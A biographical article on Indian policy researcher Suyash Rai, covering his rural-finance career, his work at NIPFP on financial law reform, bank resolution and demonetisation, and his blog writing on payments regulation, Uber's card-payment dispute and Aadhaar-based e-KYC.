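# Suyash Rai: career and writings on regulation and public institutions in India

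## Education and early work in banking and rural finance

Suyash Rai is an Indian policy researcher who writes about financial regulation, public finance and how well the Indian state works. He trained in computer science and then in rural management, and worked for a large private bank and for a trust that built financial companies for villages. He moved into policy research in 2011, when he joined the National Institute of Public Finance and Policy (NIPFP) in New Delhi, where he stayed almost eight years. In 2018 or 2019 he moved to Carnegie India, the New Delhi centre of an American think tank, the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, which he has since left. His author page on The Leap Blog, an Indian economics and policy blog, was opened in 2013 and lists 21 posts, from a July 2012 piece on payments to a December 2024 piece on financial inclusion.

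Few dates are available for Rai's life before 2011. The fullest official biography, Carnegie Endowment's *Suyash Rai*, lists his degrees and employers without dates, as does the shorter *Suyash Ramchandra Rai* from CRDF, an Indian research foundation that names him as a director. Nearly every early date below, and most of the information about his motives, comes from Rai himself in The Seen and the Unseen's *Suyash Rai Embraces India's Complexity*, a long podcast interview that Amit Varma recorded in Delhi in August 2022 and released that December.

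### Two degrees in Gujarat

Rai earned a bachelor's degree in computer science from Sardar Patel University and then a postgraduate diploma in management from the Institute of Rural Management Anand (IRMA), both in the same part of Gujarat, in western India. Indian employers treat such a diploma much like an MBA, and Rai calls his an MBA.

Verghese Kurien, who built up India's dairy cooperatives from the town of Anand, founded the business school IRMA in 1979 to train managers for farmers' cooperatives, development agencies and other rural organisations. Its students learn accounting and marketing, as at other business schools, but also do fieldwork in villages.

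Neither course has a published date. Rai was nearly 39 when he spoke to Varma, so if he studied at the usual ages, he was a student in the first half of the 2000s, or perhaps slightly later. That fits with his internship with the government of Gujarat in about 2005, the only early assignment he has described at any length.

Rai's internship was on irrigation in Gujarat, where a major canal feeds minor canals that branch off to the villages. A one-page government order had handed the minor canals over to the villagers, who were to decide who got water and when, enforce their own rules and carry out small repairs. They could call in a government engineer for large repairs. Rai's job was to find out whether this worked. The danger was that farmers near the head of a canal would take what they liked and leave those at the tail short. Rai told Varma that he visited 12 villages and that in each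 one the head and the tail received the same amount of water. Farmers at the tail told him they were doing better than before.

He interprets this through the work of Elinor Ostrom, the American political scientist who studied how communities manage shared resources, and draws from it the principle that decisions should be made at the lowest level that can make them efficiently. His evidence is limited to a dozen villages, recalled some 17 years later, and he did not mention any comparison with villages still under government management. He was still using the example in 2022 to argue that the Indian state tries to run too many things, so the internship seems to have mattered to him.

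He also dates his habit of reading to these years. At school he had read mostly fiction, and he took up serious non-fiction only in college. He once spent all 8,000 rupees of his pay from an internship at a bookshop in Baroda, where he let the owner choose the books. He began philosophy with Plato's *Gorgias*, unaware that people usually start with commentaries. None of this was part of his formal training, and he later described himself as an outsider among the lawyers and economists he worked with in government. The only other training the Carnegie Endowment mentions is certificates in risk management and business valuation.

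### Who regulates Indian finance

Rai began his career in finance, an industry in which the state is heavily involved, and his later writing assumes some knowledge of the state's role. Banks take money from depositors who may want it back at any time and lend it to borrowers who repay over years. Depositors cannot inspect the loans, so a financial regulator does so on their behalf. It decides who may open a bank, requires the owners to put up enough of their own money to absorb losses, examines the books and punishes breaches. Regulators also write rules on how firms treat customers, such as what a salesman must disclose about an insurance policy. If a firm still fails, some authority has to close it, sell it or restructure it before panic spreads. This task is known as resolution, and Rai later spent several years working on it.

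The Reserve Bank of India (RBI), the country's central bank, issues the currency, sets interest rates, and regulates banks and payments. Other agencies regulate securities and insurance. The Ministry of Finance is above these regulators. It prepares the national budget, runs the central tax system, drafts financial laws for Parliament, and manages the government's shareholdings in public sector banks. The government therefore owns many of the banks that the RBI supervises, and Rai discusses this arrangement repeatedly in his work.

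Besides keeping banks safe, the RBI has long pushed them to expand into the countryside, a history Rajeshwar Rao traced in his 2025 speech *Moving the boundaries of financial inclusion*. A meeting of the National Credit Council in July 1968 prepared the way for priority sector lending, under which banks must direct part of their credit to favoured borrowers such as farmers. A year later, the government nationalised a group of private banks. During the 1970s, the RBI made banks open a set number of rural branches for every urban one. In 2005, around the time Rai was visiting canals, it introduced basic "no-frills" accounts and relaxed the identity checks for opening them.

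According to the World Bank's *Re-thinking Financial Systems Design in India*, an account of a conference in Chennai in August 2011, 80% of Indian villages still had no bank branch within two kilometres. Roughly half the population had a bank account and about a tenth had life insurance. More than half of small-business finance came from informal sources. Four decades of instructions to banks had not closed the gap, and the people who next hired Rai thought a different kind of firm might help close it.

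### ICICI Bank and the IFMR Trust

Rai worked as a manager at ICICI Bank, one of India's largest private banks. His department and his years there are not on record. The bank had a substantial rural business in the 2000s, and the career of Bindu Ananth, who also studied at IRMA, shows what a graduate could do there. According to the World Bank's *Bindu Ananth*, Ananth worked in the bank's microfinance practice from 2001 to 2005 and helped design a "partnership model" for wholesale lending, in which the bank financed microfinance institutions that made small loans to poor households. In 2007 Ananth led new product development in the bank's rural finance business. Given where Rai went next, he may well have worked in or near the same business, but that is a guess.

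According to Business India's *Dvara transforms the lives of the underserved by leveraging innovative financial solutions*, Ananth and Nachiket Mor founded the IFMR Trust in 2008 with colleagues from ICICI Bank. Its initials came from the Institute for Financial Management and Research, a business school in Chennai, and it renamed itself Dvara Trust in 2018. Rai left for NIPFP in 2011, so he spent at most about three years at the Trust.

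The Trust's stated mission was that every individual and every enterprise in India should have access to complete financial services. Microfinance, by contrast, had grown by selling poor people one product, a small loan, often made to groups of borrowers who were responsible for each other's repayments. But a farming household with one harvest a year needs somewhere safe to keep the harvest money until the next one and some protection if the crop fails or the main earner dies, as well as credit for seed. A loan alone provides only the credit, and it makes things worse if the crop fails.

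The Trust responded with a branch network called Kshetriya Gramin Financial Services (KGFS), which means "regional rural financial services". KGFS companies opened branches in remote districts and offered a range of services from each. They provided some services as lenders in their own right and others as "business correspondents", agents through which a bank serves customers it cannot reach itself. Outsiders found the Trust hard to classify. Center for Global Development's *The IFMR Trust* (2009), a blog post from the Washington think tank, compared trying to place it on a family tree of microfinance to a biologist's encounter with a platypus. Center for Global Development's *Welcome Coverage, but Not Quite Scrutiny, of KGFS* (2012), a later post on the same blog, called the approach radical, said it looked like alchemy from the outside, and suggested in its title that KGFS had so far received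 more admiration than scrutiny.

The plan went beyond branches because rural lenders also needed money to lend. The World Bank's *India's Vision for Technology and Financial Inclusion*, which features an interview with Ananth, then the Trust's president, lists the Trust's four main investments. IFMR Rural Finance ran the village business. IFMR Capital guaranteed the debts of well-run microfinance institutions, IFMR Mezzanine lent to newer ones on terms that let other creditors be repaid first, and IFMR Ventures helped rural enterprises to borrow.

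The Trust thought that investors such as a mutual fund in Mumbai had money to invest but no way to judge ten thousand small loans in Tamil Nadu. IFMR Capital acted as an intermediary and, according to Outlook Business' *IFMR Holdings*, won investors' trust by making itself a subordinated investor. If a pool of village loans were worth 100 rupees, for example, and IFMR Capital put in ten of them on subordinated terms, it would bear the first ten rupees of losses before other investors lost anything. This gave it good reason to check the loans carefully, and outsiders knew it. The investing arms of ICICI, Reliance and HDFC were the first to lend the group capital. In the first nine months of the 2015–16 financial year, well after Rai had left, the group had revenue of 2.16 billion rupees and an after-tax profit of 155 million. Those are respectable figures for a business, but they don't show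 whether village households were better off.

There is little record of Rai's own work at the Trust. The only task he has mentioned is helping to organise a conference on financial system reform, which changed his career.

He also worked as a consultant for the Consultative Group to Assist the Poor (CGAP), a body housed at the World Bank that studies poor people's access to finance. His biographies do not give the dates or subject of that work, and it may belong to his later years at NIPFP. A typical CGAP project of the period was *Scenarios for Branchless Banking in 2020* (2009), for which CGAP and the British aid ministry consulted almost 200 experts from more than 30 countries. CGAP expected banking through phones and local agents to spread almost everywhere. It was much less sure that large numbers of people without bank accounts would use these channels for services other than payments,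 such as saving or borrowing. Rai wrote about these subjects in several blog posts.

### The conference and the move to Delhi

The conference Rai helped to organise was probably the first IFMR Financial Systems Design Conference, held in Chennai on 5 and 6 August 2011, where the figures on village branches came up. Its subject and date fit his account, although the World Bank article does not mention him.

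The participants asked what jobs a financial system has to do, rather than dividing finance in the usual way into banks, insurers and funds. They settled on three jobs: dealing with customers, passing risks on to those better able to bear them, and holding the remaining risks in large institutions.

Participants complained that Indian practice expected customers to protect themselves by becoming financially literate, while the firms that sold them products had almost no responsibility for how things turned out. Rules overlapped because they were based on the type of institution rather than the service. Participants also wanted better procedures for recovering bad debts and noted that hardly anyone in India had thought about personal bankruptcy. Most of the large institutions were government-owned, which seemed to prevent crises, but participants believed it also weakened the incentive to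 manage risk well.

The conference participants left with a list of research questions, including whether widening access to finance makes the system less stable, how far a firm should be liable for the advice it gives, and whether a government that will not privatise its banks could own them in a less damaging way, for instance through a holding company. Some of these concerns recur in Rai's later work. In June 2013 he was writing on The Leap Blog about how to identify each person in a financial firm who deals with customers. But these concerns were common among Indian financial reformers in 2011, so the overlap is weak evidence that he took them from the conference or put them on its agenda.

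One guest at the conference Rai organised was an NIPFP professor he calls only Ajay in the interview, almost certainly the economist Ajay Shah. Shah had already co-written a report on financial reform for the Ministry of Finance, *Reforming the Indian Financial System* (Patnaik and Shah 2010), which assessed how far reform had gone. The government was now setting up the Financial Sector Legislative Reforms Commission (FSLRC), a body of experts that would propose a rewrite of India's financial laws. The commission needed researchers, and Shah offered Rai a place.

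By his own account, Rai had no plan to go into policy. The job at the commission appealed to him because the commission had two years for its work, while policy research often has to be rushed, which he found unsatisfying. He meant to finish the job and then return to the private sector, perhaps to microfinance.

In 2011, Rai joined the National Institute of Public Finance and Policy (NIPFP), an autonomous research body under the Ministry of Finance that he has called "semi-Sarkari", or half governmental. Its founder, the economist Raja Chelliah, worked for many years on reforming India's taxes. NIPFP's researchers pursue some questions of their own, but they mainly work with ministries and public agencies, supplying analysis that officials can use or ignore.

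## Research on financial law and public finance at NIPFP

The FSLRC, the commission that brought Rai to Delhi, had to rewrite almost all of India's financial law. The oldest statutes dated from the 1870s, and Parliament had amended them piecemeal. Pandey and Patnaik (2019), in *Financial Sector Reforms in India*, trace the project to a series of expert committees that began in 2005. The committees broadly agreed on what to reform, but most of their proposals needed new laws, so the Ministry of Finance set up the FSLRC in March 2011 under a former judge, B. N. Srikrishna. Two years later the commission delivered a draft Indian Financial Code of 450 sections.

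The old laws divided finance by type of institution, as participants at the Chennai conference had complained, so a product that straddled two categories could end up with two regulators or none. Unit-linked insurance plans, for example, combine life cover with an investment in shares and bonds. Both the insurance regulator and the Securities and Exchange Board of India (SEBI) claimed authority over them, and the insurance regulator won only after a period of confusion.

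Under the Code, the RBI would have kept regulating banking and payments, and a new Unified Financial Authority would have regulated the rest of finance. Customers of any financial firm could have complained to a single redress agency with a presence in every district. A committee would have set interest rates by vote to meet a target chosen by the ministry. A separate agency would have managed the government's debt, because the RBI has a conflict of interest when it both borrows for the government and sets interest rates. Patnaik and Shah (2014), who were hardly neutral because both had worked on the commission's research, saw a larger change in the Code. They thought the existing laws assumed a benevolent state and put few checks on it.

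The chairman and six other members signed the report of the Financial Sector Legislative Reforms Commission (2013), and four of those six added notes of dissent. Raghuram Rajan, who had chaired one of the earlier committees, criticised the proposals when he was governor of the RBI. A reader commenting on *Raghuram Rajan's criticism of FSLRC* (2014), a Leap Blog post, asked why someone with no experience of finance had chaired the commission.

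The government then took up the Code's proposals separately. It went furthest on monetary policy, where a 2016 amendment to the RBI's governing law created the rate-setting committee and made inflation targeting a statutory objective. The 2015 Finance Bill included the debt agency, but the government withdrew the proposal that April. When Pandey and Patnaik reviewed progress in May 2019, the redress agency had not advanced beyond a task force report. One tribunal heard appeals against the securities, insurance and pension regulators, but there was still nowhere to appeal against the RBI.

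Rai's contribution to the Code is hard to determine because Shah led the two research teams, one from NIPFP and one from a securities-market institute, as a single unit, and the acknowledgements thank most of the young researchers as a group. They name Bindu Ananth, of Rai's former employer, among the outside reviewers. Rai's views are easier to trace because he and his colleagues continued to explain the Code on The Leap Blog, and once criticised part of it.

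He stayed at NIPFP after the commission finished. According to the Carnegie Endowment, his work there also covered infrastructure regulation, fiscal management and public administration, and he has published papers on fiscal and infrastructure policy. He also consulted for the Ministry of Finance. On the blog, he wrote about coal policy in 2014 and about tax data and the national budget in early 2017. He also wrote there about payments, Aadhaar and data protection.

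### Ponzi schemes and the gap between regulators

A month after the commission reported, the Saradha Group was in the news, reportedly owing the public more than 200 billion rupees. Parsheera and Rai (2013) used the affair to argue for the Code in *Correctly defining the scope of financial regulation*. They were worried about Ponzi schemes, in which the operator pays old investors with money from new ones until too few new investors join.

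Parsheera and Rai pointed out that Saradha's activities could have fitted any of four legal descriptions, each under a different authority, and that it had sought permission from none of them. The same ambiguity would arise if a company collected monthly payments from villagers and promised them a plot of land, or their money back with interest, after three years. If the company is investing the pooled money on their behalf, it is running a collective investment scheme, which SEBI regulates. If the villagers are saving together and taking turns to receive the pot, it is a chit fund, which is a matter for the state government. If the company is borrowing to finance its own business, it comes under the Registrar of Companies, and if it is taking deposits as a finance company, it comes under the RBI. Each authority can plausibly believe that another is responsible.

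To address this, the Code defined products by what they do. An investment scheme was any arrangement in which people contribute money or property to share in the profits, provided that they do not run it day to day and that the operator either pools their contributions or manages the property as a whole. The imaginary company meets both conditions, whatever it calls itself. SEBI's existing law exempted chit funds and cooperative societies, among others, while the Code had no statutory exemptions. If a new product fell outside the definitions, the central government could add it without waiting for Parliament.

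A definition this broad also covers twenty neighbours saving together, and full supervision would crush them. Rai and Parsheera (2013), in *Regulatory strategy for savings/investment schemes, that would address ponzi schemes*, took up this problem on the same day. They described four tests in the Code for deciding which firms need "safety and soundness" regulation, the expensive kind that covers capital, investments and risk management. A regulator would ask how hard it is for customers to see what the firm owns, how hard its promise is to keep, how little influence customers have over its managers, and how much damage its failure would do. A high score on one test would not be enough. Rai and Parsheera applied the tests to five invented firms:

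| Firm | Money held (rupees) | Customers | Safety and soundness regulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank | 100 billion | 10 million | Intense |
| Large chit fund | 10 billion | 10 million | Intense |
| Mutual fund | 100 billion | 10 million | Some, to check prudence and fair reporting |
| Hedge fund | 10 billion | 50 | Largely exempt |
| Local chit fund | 10,000 | 20 | Largely exempt |

A mutual fund that holds as much money as a bank gets lighter treatment because it promises no fixed return and its investments have visible market prices. The bank must repay deposits in full on demand, even if its loans are performing badly. Rai and Parsheera wanted the law to state principles rather than list types of institutions, because firms could get around a list.

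The posts deal better with which authority is responsible than with how it would catch a fraud. Their other example was MMM, a scheme then spreading through rural India that claimed returns of over 40% a month. Its founder, Sergey Mavrodi, was a convicted fraudster. The posts argued that he would probably have failed the Code's test of who is fit to run a financial firm, but the test would have helped only if he had applied. A single regulator could not have passed the case to someone else, but it would still have had to find the scheme and stop it.

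Others, including the RBI deputy governor S. S. Mundra, came to share their diagnosis. In Firstpost's *RBI blames regulatory vacuum for rising fraudulent ponzi schemes*, Mundra partly blamed the rise on India's habit of regulating institutions instead of activities. Parliament later banned unregulated deposit schemes, but the ban did not replace the older divisions in regulation. SCC Online's *Ponzi Schemes in India* lists the ban alongside the Chit Funds Act of 1982, a 1978 law on money circulation schemes and the Companies Act of 2013, all of which still govern deposit-taking.

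### Rules that escape the rule-making process

Indian regulators issue circulars, letters, orders and instructions as well as formal regulations, and firms often cannot tell which of these bind them. A foreign investor, for example, had to reconcile the exchange-control regulations with government press notes and a consolidated policy document. Under the Code, a regulator could make binding rules only by issuing regulations, after consulting the public and weighing costs against benefits.

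*Difficulties with Special Guidance and General Guidance in the IFC* (2014), which Rai wrote with Burman, Datta and two others, argued that two sections of the Code would undo this. Section 56 let a regulator publish general guidance on the law and its own objectives. Section 57 let anyone ask for special guidance on a particular transaction. Guidance needed no cost-benefit analysis, so a regulator in a hurry would have good reason to use it in place of a regulation. Its staff and the firms would then begin to treat the guidance as binding.

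Their evidence came from the United States, where agencies must consult the public before making a rule but can skip this step for "interpretative rules" and policy statements. They cited research showing that the Food and Drug Administration adopted half as many regulations through the full procedure in the mid-1990s as in the early 1980s. The drop fits their argument, though a change in political attitudes to regulation could also have contributed. American courts strike down disguised rules case by case, but it is often hard to tell which parts of a document are in fact rules.

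Burman and colleagues wanted to delete section 57 and reduce general guidance to a reader's guide that collects existing regulations and published orders. Any linking text would carry a notice that it was not binding. Under their proposal, a tribunal could order a regulator to remove passages that read like commands, and anyone could petition for a change to a regulation and get a public answer with reasons.

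Deleting section 57 would have had a drawback, which the post passes over rather quickly. A firm planning something new may badly want to know the regulator's view before it spends the money. The post argues that an interpretation given to one firm should apply to all, and that if firms keep needing private rulings, the regulations are unclear and should be rewritten. That is a reasonable long-term aim, but it is of little use to a firm that has to decide soon.

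### Resolution and the failed Bill of 2017

Rai's most direct official role in any part of the Code was in resolution, the procedure for dealing with a failing financial firm. The Carnegie Endowment lists him as a member of the finance ministry committee that drafted a code on the subject. An RBI advisory group had already considered resolution in 1999, the FSLRC had proposed a Resolution Corporation, and a 2014 working group had recommended a single authority independent of the regulators. According to Cyril Amarchand Mangaldas' *Financial Regulatory Bulletin* (2017), the committee followed the same principle, that financial firms need their own framework, and aligned its draft with international standards.

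The ministry published a draft Bill in September 2016, and the Cabinet approved the Financial Resolution and Deposit Insurance Bill on 14 June 2017. Five days later, in *Movement on the law for the Resolution Corporation* (2017), Rai explained why India needed the Bill. He signed the post as an NIPFP researcher and did not mention that he was on the committee.

Rai's case starts from how little of a bank's money belongs to its owners. Indian banks typically hold assets worth 18 to 20 times their capital. At 20 times, a bank with 100 rupees of loans has 5 rupees of its owners' money behind them. If 6 rupees of loans go bad, the bank can no longer repay everyone in full. When governments expect such a failure to be chaotic, they rescue the bank with public money, and bankers who expect a rescue take more risks. Regulators respond by keeping new banks out, which reduces competition.

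Rai found several faults in the existing system. Resolution was mostly the job of the regulator that had licensed the firm, and regulators tend to be slow to admit that their own supervision has failed. They could force a merger or wind up a firm but had few other powers, and none to resolve public sector banks. Cases could last more than a decade. The new bankruptcy code for ordinary companies would not help, because it relies on creditors to run the process, and a bank's creditors include huge numbers of small depositors who could hardly do that.

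Under the 2016 draft, a regulator would supervise a healthy firm and try to rescue a weakening one, while the Resolution Corporation received information only through the regulator. As the firm neared failure, the Corporation could order it to protect its assets and make itself easier to sell. Once it failed, the Corporation would take charge and usually sell all or part of it by competitive bidding. The version that reached Parliament on 10 August 2017 would also have replaced the existing deposit insurer with the Corporation, according to PRS Legislative Research's *The Financial Resolution and Deposit Insurance Bill, 2017*. Firms would fall into five risk categories, from "low" to "critical", and the Corporation would take over those rated "critical". PRS pointed out in *Resolving failure of financial firms* that a firm could not appeal against its category.

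If nobody would buy the firm, the Corporation could "bail it in", making its creditors pay for its recovery. Suppose the bank with 100 rupees of loans owes 10 rupees to bondholders and 85 to depositors, and then loses 6 rupees. The owners' 5 rupees are gone and the bank is 1 rupee short. The Corporation could cancel 1 rupee of bonds and turn another 5 into shares. Without any taxpayer money, the bank would then have 94 rupees of loans, 85 of deposits, 4 of bonds and 5 of fresh capital.

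But a bigger loss could use up the bonds, and the Bill allowed the Corporation to convert uninsured deposits, those above the insurance limit, into bank capital. Depositors feared for their life savings. They already faced some risk, since deposit insurance had always had a limit and customers had lost money when cooperative banks failed, but few people had thought about that risk before the Bill spelled it out. Rai had written in his post that a bail-in usually converts junior debt and may reduce "other types of claims", but he had not discussed deposits.

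Mondaq's *Regulatory Bodies, Industry Participants Raise Objections To New Bankruptcy Bill* reported that the RBI, the insurance regulator and the banking industry also opposed the Bill while a joint committee of Parliament was studying it. Rai had expected some friction between the regulators and the Corporation and called it a healthy check.

The government dropped the Bill in July 2018. The Lok Sabha's *Withdrawn of Financial Resolution and Deposit Insurance Bill, 2017* (2018) records minister of state Pon Radhakrishnan asking the lower house for leave to withdraw it. Pandey and Patnaik called this a missed opportunity and thought the government could have removed the bail-in clause and kept the rest. In May 2019 India still had no special mechanism for resolving banks, and the government was still putting taxpayers' money into weak ones. The ordinary bankruptcy code covered financial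 firms only if the government named them.

Rai had cited the United States as proof that resolution works. By his count, more than 600 American banks had failed since the 2008 crisis without a single run, because depositors trusted the system. But that system was more than 80 years old. An Indian resolution corporation would have started without that trust, and the lack of trust was largely why the Bill failed.

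### Demonetisation

On the evening of 8 November 2016 the government announced that 500 and 1,000 rupee notes would stop being legal tender at midnight. These were about 86% of the currency in circulation. People could deposit the old notes in banks or exchange small amounts. The government said it was targeting counterfeit money, terrorism and "black money", meaning wealth hidden from the tax authorities.

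Less than a week later, in *Trumping black money*, Rai (2016) tried to estimate whether the measure was worth its cost. He separated the existing stock of black money from the activities that create it. He thought the measure would do almost nothing about the activities because it did not make tax evaders more likely to be caught. Most of the stock was in property, gold and other assets. He imagined a man with 1 billion rupees of hidden wealth, 100 million of it in cash, who sells the cash to a launderer for 60 million in new notes. The man loses 4% of his fortune, and the launderer makes a profit.

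Rai weighed this against the costs to everyone else, such as lost trade and wages, the printing of new notes and the harassment of honest taxpayers. He argued that a rupee lost by an innocent person should count for more than a rupee lost by a tax evader. To estimate how much more, he asked 12 acquaintances what they would pay to make an unknown corrupt person lose 100 rupees. The average answer was 2.46 rupees. He called the result very crude and settled on a more lenient rule, under which costs to honest people should count at least ten times as much. So few answers from acquaintances cannot justify any particular number, but his conclusion does not depend heavily on it, since he thought the costs might exceed the benefits in any case.

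Rai (2016) returned to the subject on 2 December with better figures in *The Demonetisation Decision*. A finance ministry study of more than 23,000 tax-raid warrants had found that cash averaged 4.88% of the undisclosed income admitted. If hoarders lost 40% of their cash in laundering it, they would lose about 2% of their hidden wealth. Counterfeits amounted to roughly 4 billion rupees, or 0.022% of the currency. By contrast, a private research firm estimated just part of the first-round loss of output at 1.3 trillion rupees.

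The essay's most original argument is that a shortage of notes disrupts poor families' finances even if they have nothing to deposit, because they constantly move small sums so that they can eat on days without income. Some defenders of the policy had said that poor households would hardly notice it because they had little cash saved. Rai answered with household financial diaries, which record every payment and loan over a year. A tailor's household in Uttar Pradesh ended its year with about $98 in assets, but had handled some $717 in deposits, withdrawals, shop credit and wage advances.

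Beyond the costs, Rai objected that the government had made the law unpredictable by promising to exchange notes until the end of December and then abruptly stopping. He also thought it had treated everyone with cash as a suspect and damaged the RBI's reputation for independence. Rai, whose institute came under the finance ministry, described these views as personal. He did not think the government had meant to do so much harm. He suspected that a very small group had started from wrong assumptions, especially about how much of the cash was black money.

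Later figures support him on that point. Janata Weekly's *Five Years Later, it's Even More Clear that Demonetisation was a Disaster*, a hostile article, cites the RBI's 2017 annual report that 15.28 trillion of the 15.44 trillion rupees withdrawn had come back to the banks. The 160 billion that did not return was about an eighth of the output loss estimated in 2016. That comparison leaves out the discounts hoarders paid to launderers, and the output figure was an early forecast. But Rai's rule required the benefit to be ten times the cost, and these figures fall far short of that. *Demonetisation* (2017), from the Brussels think tank Bruegel, reported in January that forecasters had cut their growth estimates for the year by between 0.5% and 1%. It also found the political fallout remarkably mild. Rai had expected many supporters to change their minds within months, but there was little sign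 of that yet.

On 18 November, five NIPFP researchers, including Rai, raised three legal questions in a short post, *Questions of law in demonetisation* (Datta, Pandey and colleagues, 2016). They asked whether the limits on bank withdrawals were lawful, what became of the RBI governor's signed promise to honour each note, and what would happen to the assets backing notes that never came back. Other posts took up the last two questions. Datta and Sengupta (2016) discussed the governor's promise in *Demonetisation needs a Parliamentary law to be fool-proof*, when petitions were pending in eight high courts.

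Rai had already urged the RBI to keep honouring old notes and to leave limited windows open for latecomers, but the government did nearly the opposite. According to PRS Legislative Research's *Issues for Consideration*, the original notification had let people who missed the December deadline use specified RBI offices, but an emergency law of 30 December closed that route in all but two cases.

The Supreme Court considered several of the same issues, including the withdrawal limits and the constitutional protection of property. It upheld the notification by four votes to one (Supreme Court of India, 2023). The dissenting judge held that the government should have acted through legislation. The majority's decision settled whether the government had the power to act as it did, but Rai had argued that taking people's property in this way was bad policy whether or not the constitution allowed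 it.

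## Writing on payments, digital identity and data rules, 2012 to 2018

On 27 June 2012, four years before demonetisation, the RBI published a draft of a slower plan to reduce the country's use of cash. Rai's first post on The Leap Blog, eight days later, was a critique of that draft. Over the next six years he wrote about several other cases in which Indian authorities had to make rules for a new technology. He usually argued that they should attempt less and leave more to firms and customers.

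### The RBI's plan for payments

The RBI's *Payment System Draft Vision Document (2012-15)* (2012) showed that the average Indian made six non-cash payments a year, and that only about 0.6 million of the country's 10 million or more retailers could accept cards. Cheques still made up 54% of non-cash retail payments by number and 82% by value. The RBI wanted to promote electronic payments, but it also planned to replace more than 1,100 local cheque-clearing houses with three or four regional grids.

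Pundit and Rai (2012), in *RBI vision document on payments*, welcomed the aim but complained that the RBI's plan had no measurable targets, such as phasing out cheques by 2020. Without a target, nobody could later judge whether the plan had succeeded. They also saw little sense in an expensive new cheque-clearing system if cheques were on their way out.

Their larger objection was that the RBI intended to run payment systems when its main job was to regulate them. They wanted it to make providers disclose their terms, keep firms that hold customers' money solvent, and watch the few large systems whose failure would spread. They thought private firms could compete to run the rest and mostly set their own prices. The RBI had recently capped the fee that shops pay on debit card sales at 0.75%, without explaining how it chose that figure.

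Pundit and Rai also wanted phone companies and retail chains to have more freedom to offer payments, because they already reached places that banks did not. Airtel Money customers could pay one another but could not withdraw cash. Vodafone's customers could, because Vodafone had partnered with a bank, but only at outlets within 30 km of that bank. Pundit and Rai complained in the post that the RBI's vision left out non-banks. This was a little unfair, because the RBI had promised in the draft to review their role in money transfers and card machines, and to replace micromanagement with principles, although a promise to review their role committed it to very little.

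The final version, RBI's *Payment Systems in India* (2012), came out in October and kept the goal of a "less-cash society". According to Lele and Dharia in *Payments vision 2019‒2021*, the RBI had begun to set numerical goals alongside general ones by 2019, though no evidence links this change to the 2012 post. Most of the later growth in electronic payments came from the Unified Payments Interface (UPI), which moves money instantly between bank accounts by phone. The bank-owned National Payments Corporation of India (NPCI) operates it. *NPCI Value Frugality Transparency* puts UPI at about 186 billion of the 230 billion transactions NPCI handled in a year, against 0.6 billion cheques. Electronic payments took over, as Pundit and Rai had hoped, but through one dominant operator rather than the competing systems they had recommended.

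### Uber and the second factor

From 2009 the RBI required banks to add a second check to online card payments, based on information not visible on the card. This was usually a one-time code sent by text message. In 2010 the RBI clarified that the rule covered payments made with cards issued in India if they would not send foreign exchange out of the country.

Uber's service depended on that limit. Passengers stored a card number once, and after each ride Uber charged the card through a foreign gateway without requiring a code. According to *Uber's payment system flouts norms*, a 2014 press report, Uber then wired 80% of the fare back to the driver in India. On 22 August 2014 the RBI told firms to stop such routing by 31 October.

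The RBI had a reasonable case. According to an official answer in the Parliament of India, these were essentially purchases between two Indian residents, and the firms were evading the security check in a way that also sent foreign exchange abroad. Capital controls made it hard for Indian taxi companies to do the same, so Uber also had an advantage unrelated to its taxi service.

Two days after the order, Rai and Shah (2014) replied in *Shutting down Uber in India was unwise*. They multiplied 5 million taxi rides a day by three people per taxi, including the driver, and calculated that each minute cut from the payment would save 91 million hours a year. Business Standard (2014) reported the figure a day later. It assumes that every taxi ride in India would switch to the new method, which was a long way off in a country that made so few card payments.

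Rai and Shah also compared the cost of fraud with the scale of card use. Fraud involving cards, ATMs and internet banking had cost about 520 million rupees in 2012, while card payments in shops were running at 2.4 trillion rupees a year. That is roughly two rupees lost for every 10,000 spent. But the RBI was already requiring the second check online by 2012, so the low losses may be partly due to the rule. Rai and Shah accepted that the RBI's measures had improved security, but doubted that the improvement was worth taking up everyone's time and driving customers back to cash.

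They proposed instead to make payment companies liable for losses the companies could have prevented. A company that has to refund stolen money has a reason to find the cheapest check that works. For example, it might require the code when someone buys a television but not when they pay a taxi fare.

Raghuram Rajan, the RBI governor, answered the criticism in a talk on 15 September. According to Rai and Shah, he said that the RBI could not let a firm break a rule because its innovation was "cool", that the second factor had given people peace of mind, and that Western innovations were not always directly suited to India. He added that the RBI was considering some changes.

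Rai and Shah (2014), in *RBI vs. Uber, continued*, pointed out that the RBI, unlike the police, had written the rule it was enforcing and could change it. They also thought the order enforced the rule poorly because it did not cite the provisions that firms had broken and threatened no penalty. They proposed keeping two factors as the default while letting customers opt out for small payments, for example up to 1,000 rupees, or letting a provider drop the check if it accepted the risk. They drafted an announcement for the RBI that would close the loophole and start the new rules together on 1 October. That was less than six weeks after the original order, which left little time for the consultation and cost-benefit analysis they wanted the Indian Financial Code to require.

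One reader commented that Uber could have asked the RBI first, and another that it could have used a licensed mobile wallet, which customers top up in advance. Uber did adopt a wallet and said it had complied with the rule, which it called "unnecessary and burdensome", so the order did not shut the company down. In *Why no two factor authentication for advance tax payments in India?*, published in December, Varma (2014) took a position close to Rai and Shah's, that two-factor authentication should apply to all payments above some threshold, including payments to the government.

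In May 2015 the RBI stopped requiring a second authentication factor for payments of up to 2,000 rupees, but only on contactless cards. The Leap Blog (2015) objected that almost nobody in India had one. Two factors remain the norm. In later directions the RBI noted that it had never prescribed a particular factor and that the industry had mostly settled on codes sent by text message. This weakens Rai and Shah's complaint that the RBI's rules were tied to specific technologies, but not their argument about small payments.

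### Aadhaar and the cost of checking identity

Banks and other financial firms have to check who their customers are, partly to stop money laundering. These "know your customer" checks cost about as much for a labourer with small savings as for a rich client. In *A dramatic cost reduction for KYC using the e-KYC API of UIDAI*, Rai, Sharma and Sapatnekar (2014) wrote that Aadhaar could solve this problem.

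When a person enrols in Aadhaar, UIDAI records their name, date of birth, address, photograph, ten fingerprints and scans of both irises (Khera 2019). It compares these with the records already in its database so that nobody gets two numbers. To open an account through e-KYC, the customer gives their Aadhaar number and touches a fingerprint reader. The firm's software sends the number and fingerprint to UIDAI in encrypted form. If they match, UIDAI returns the customer's details and photograph, which go straight into the application form. This takes about 15 seconds. The RBI also told banks to obtain the customer's explicit permission, a step missing from the post.

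Rai and colleagues estimated that e-KYC cut the cost of opening an account by about 80%. Suppose a pension company expects to earn 100 rupees from a poor customer over the life of an account. It would lose money if the paper check cost 150 rupees, but make a profit if e-KYC reduced that to 30. They gave the example of Invest India Micro Pension Services, which sold small pensions to informal workers, many of them migrants without the right papers. About 670 million people had enrolled in Aadhaar by then, so firms still had to keep the old process for everyone else.

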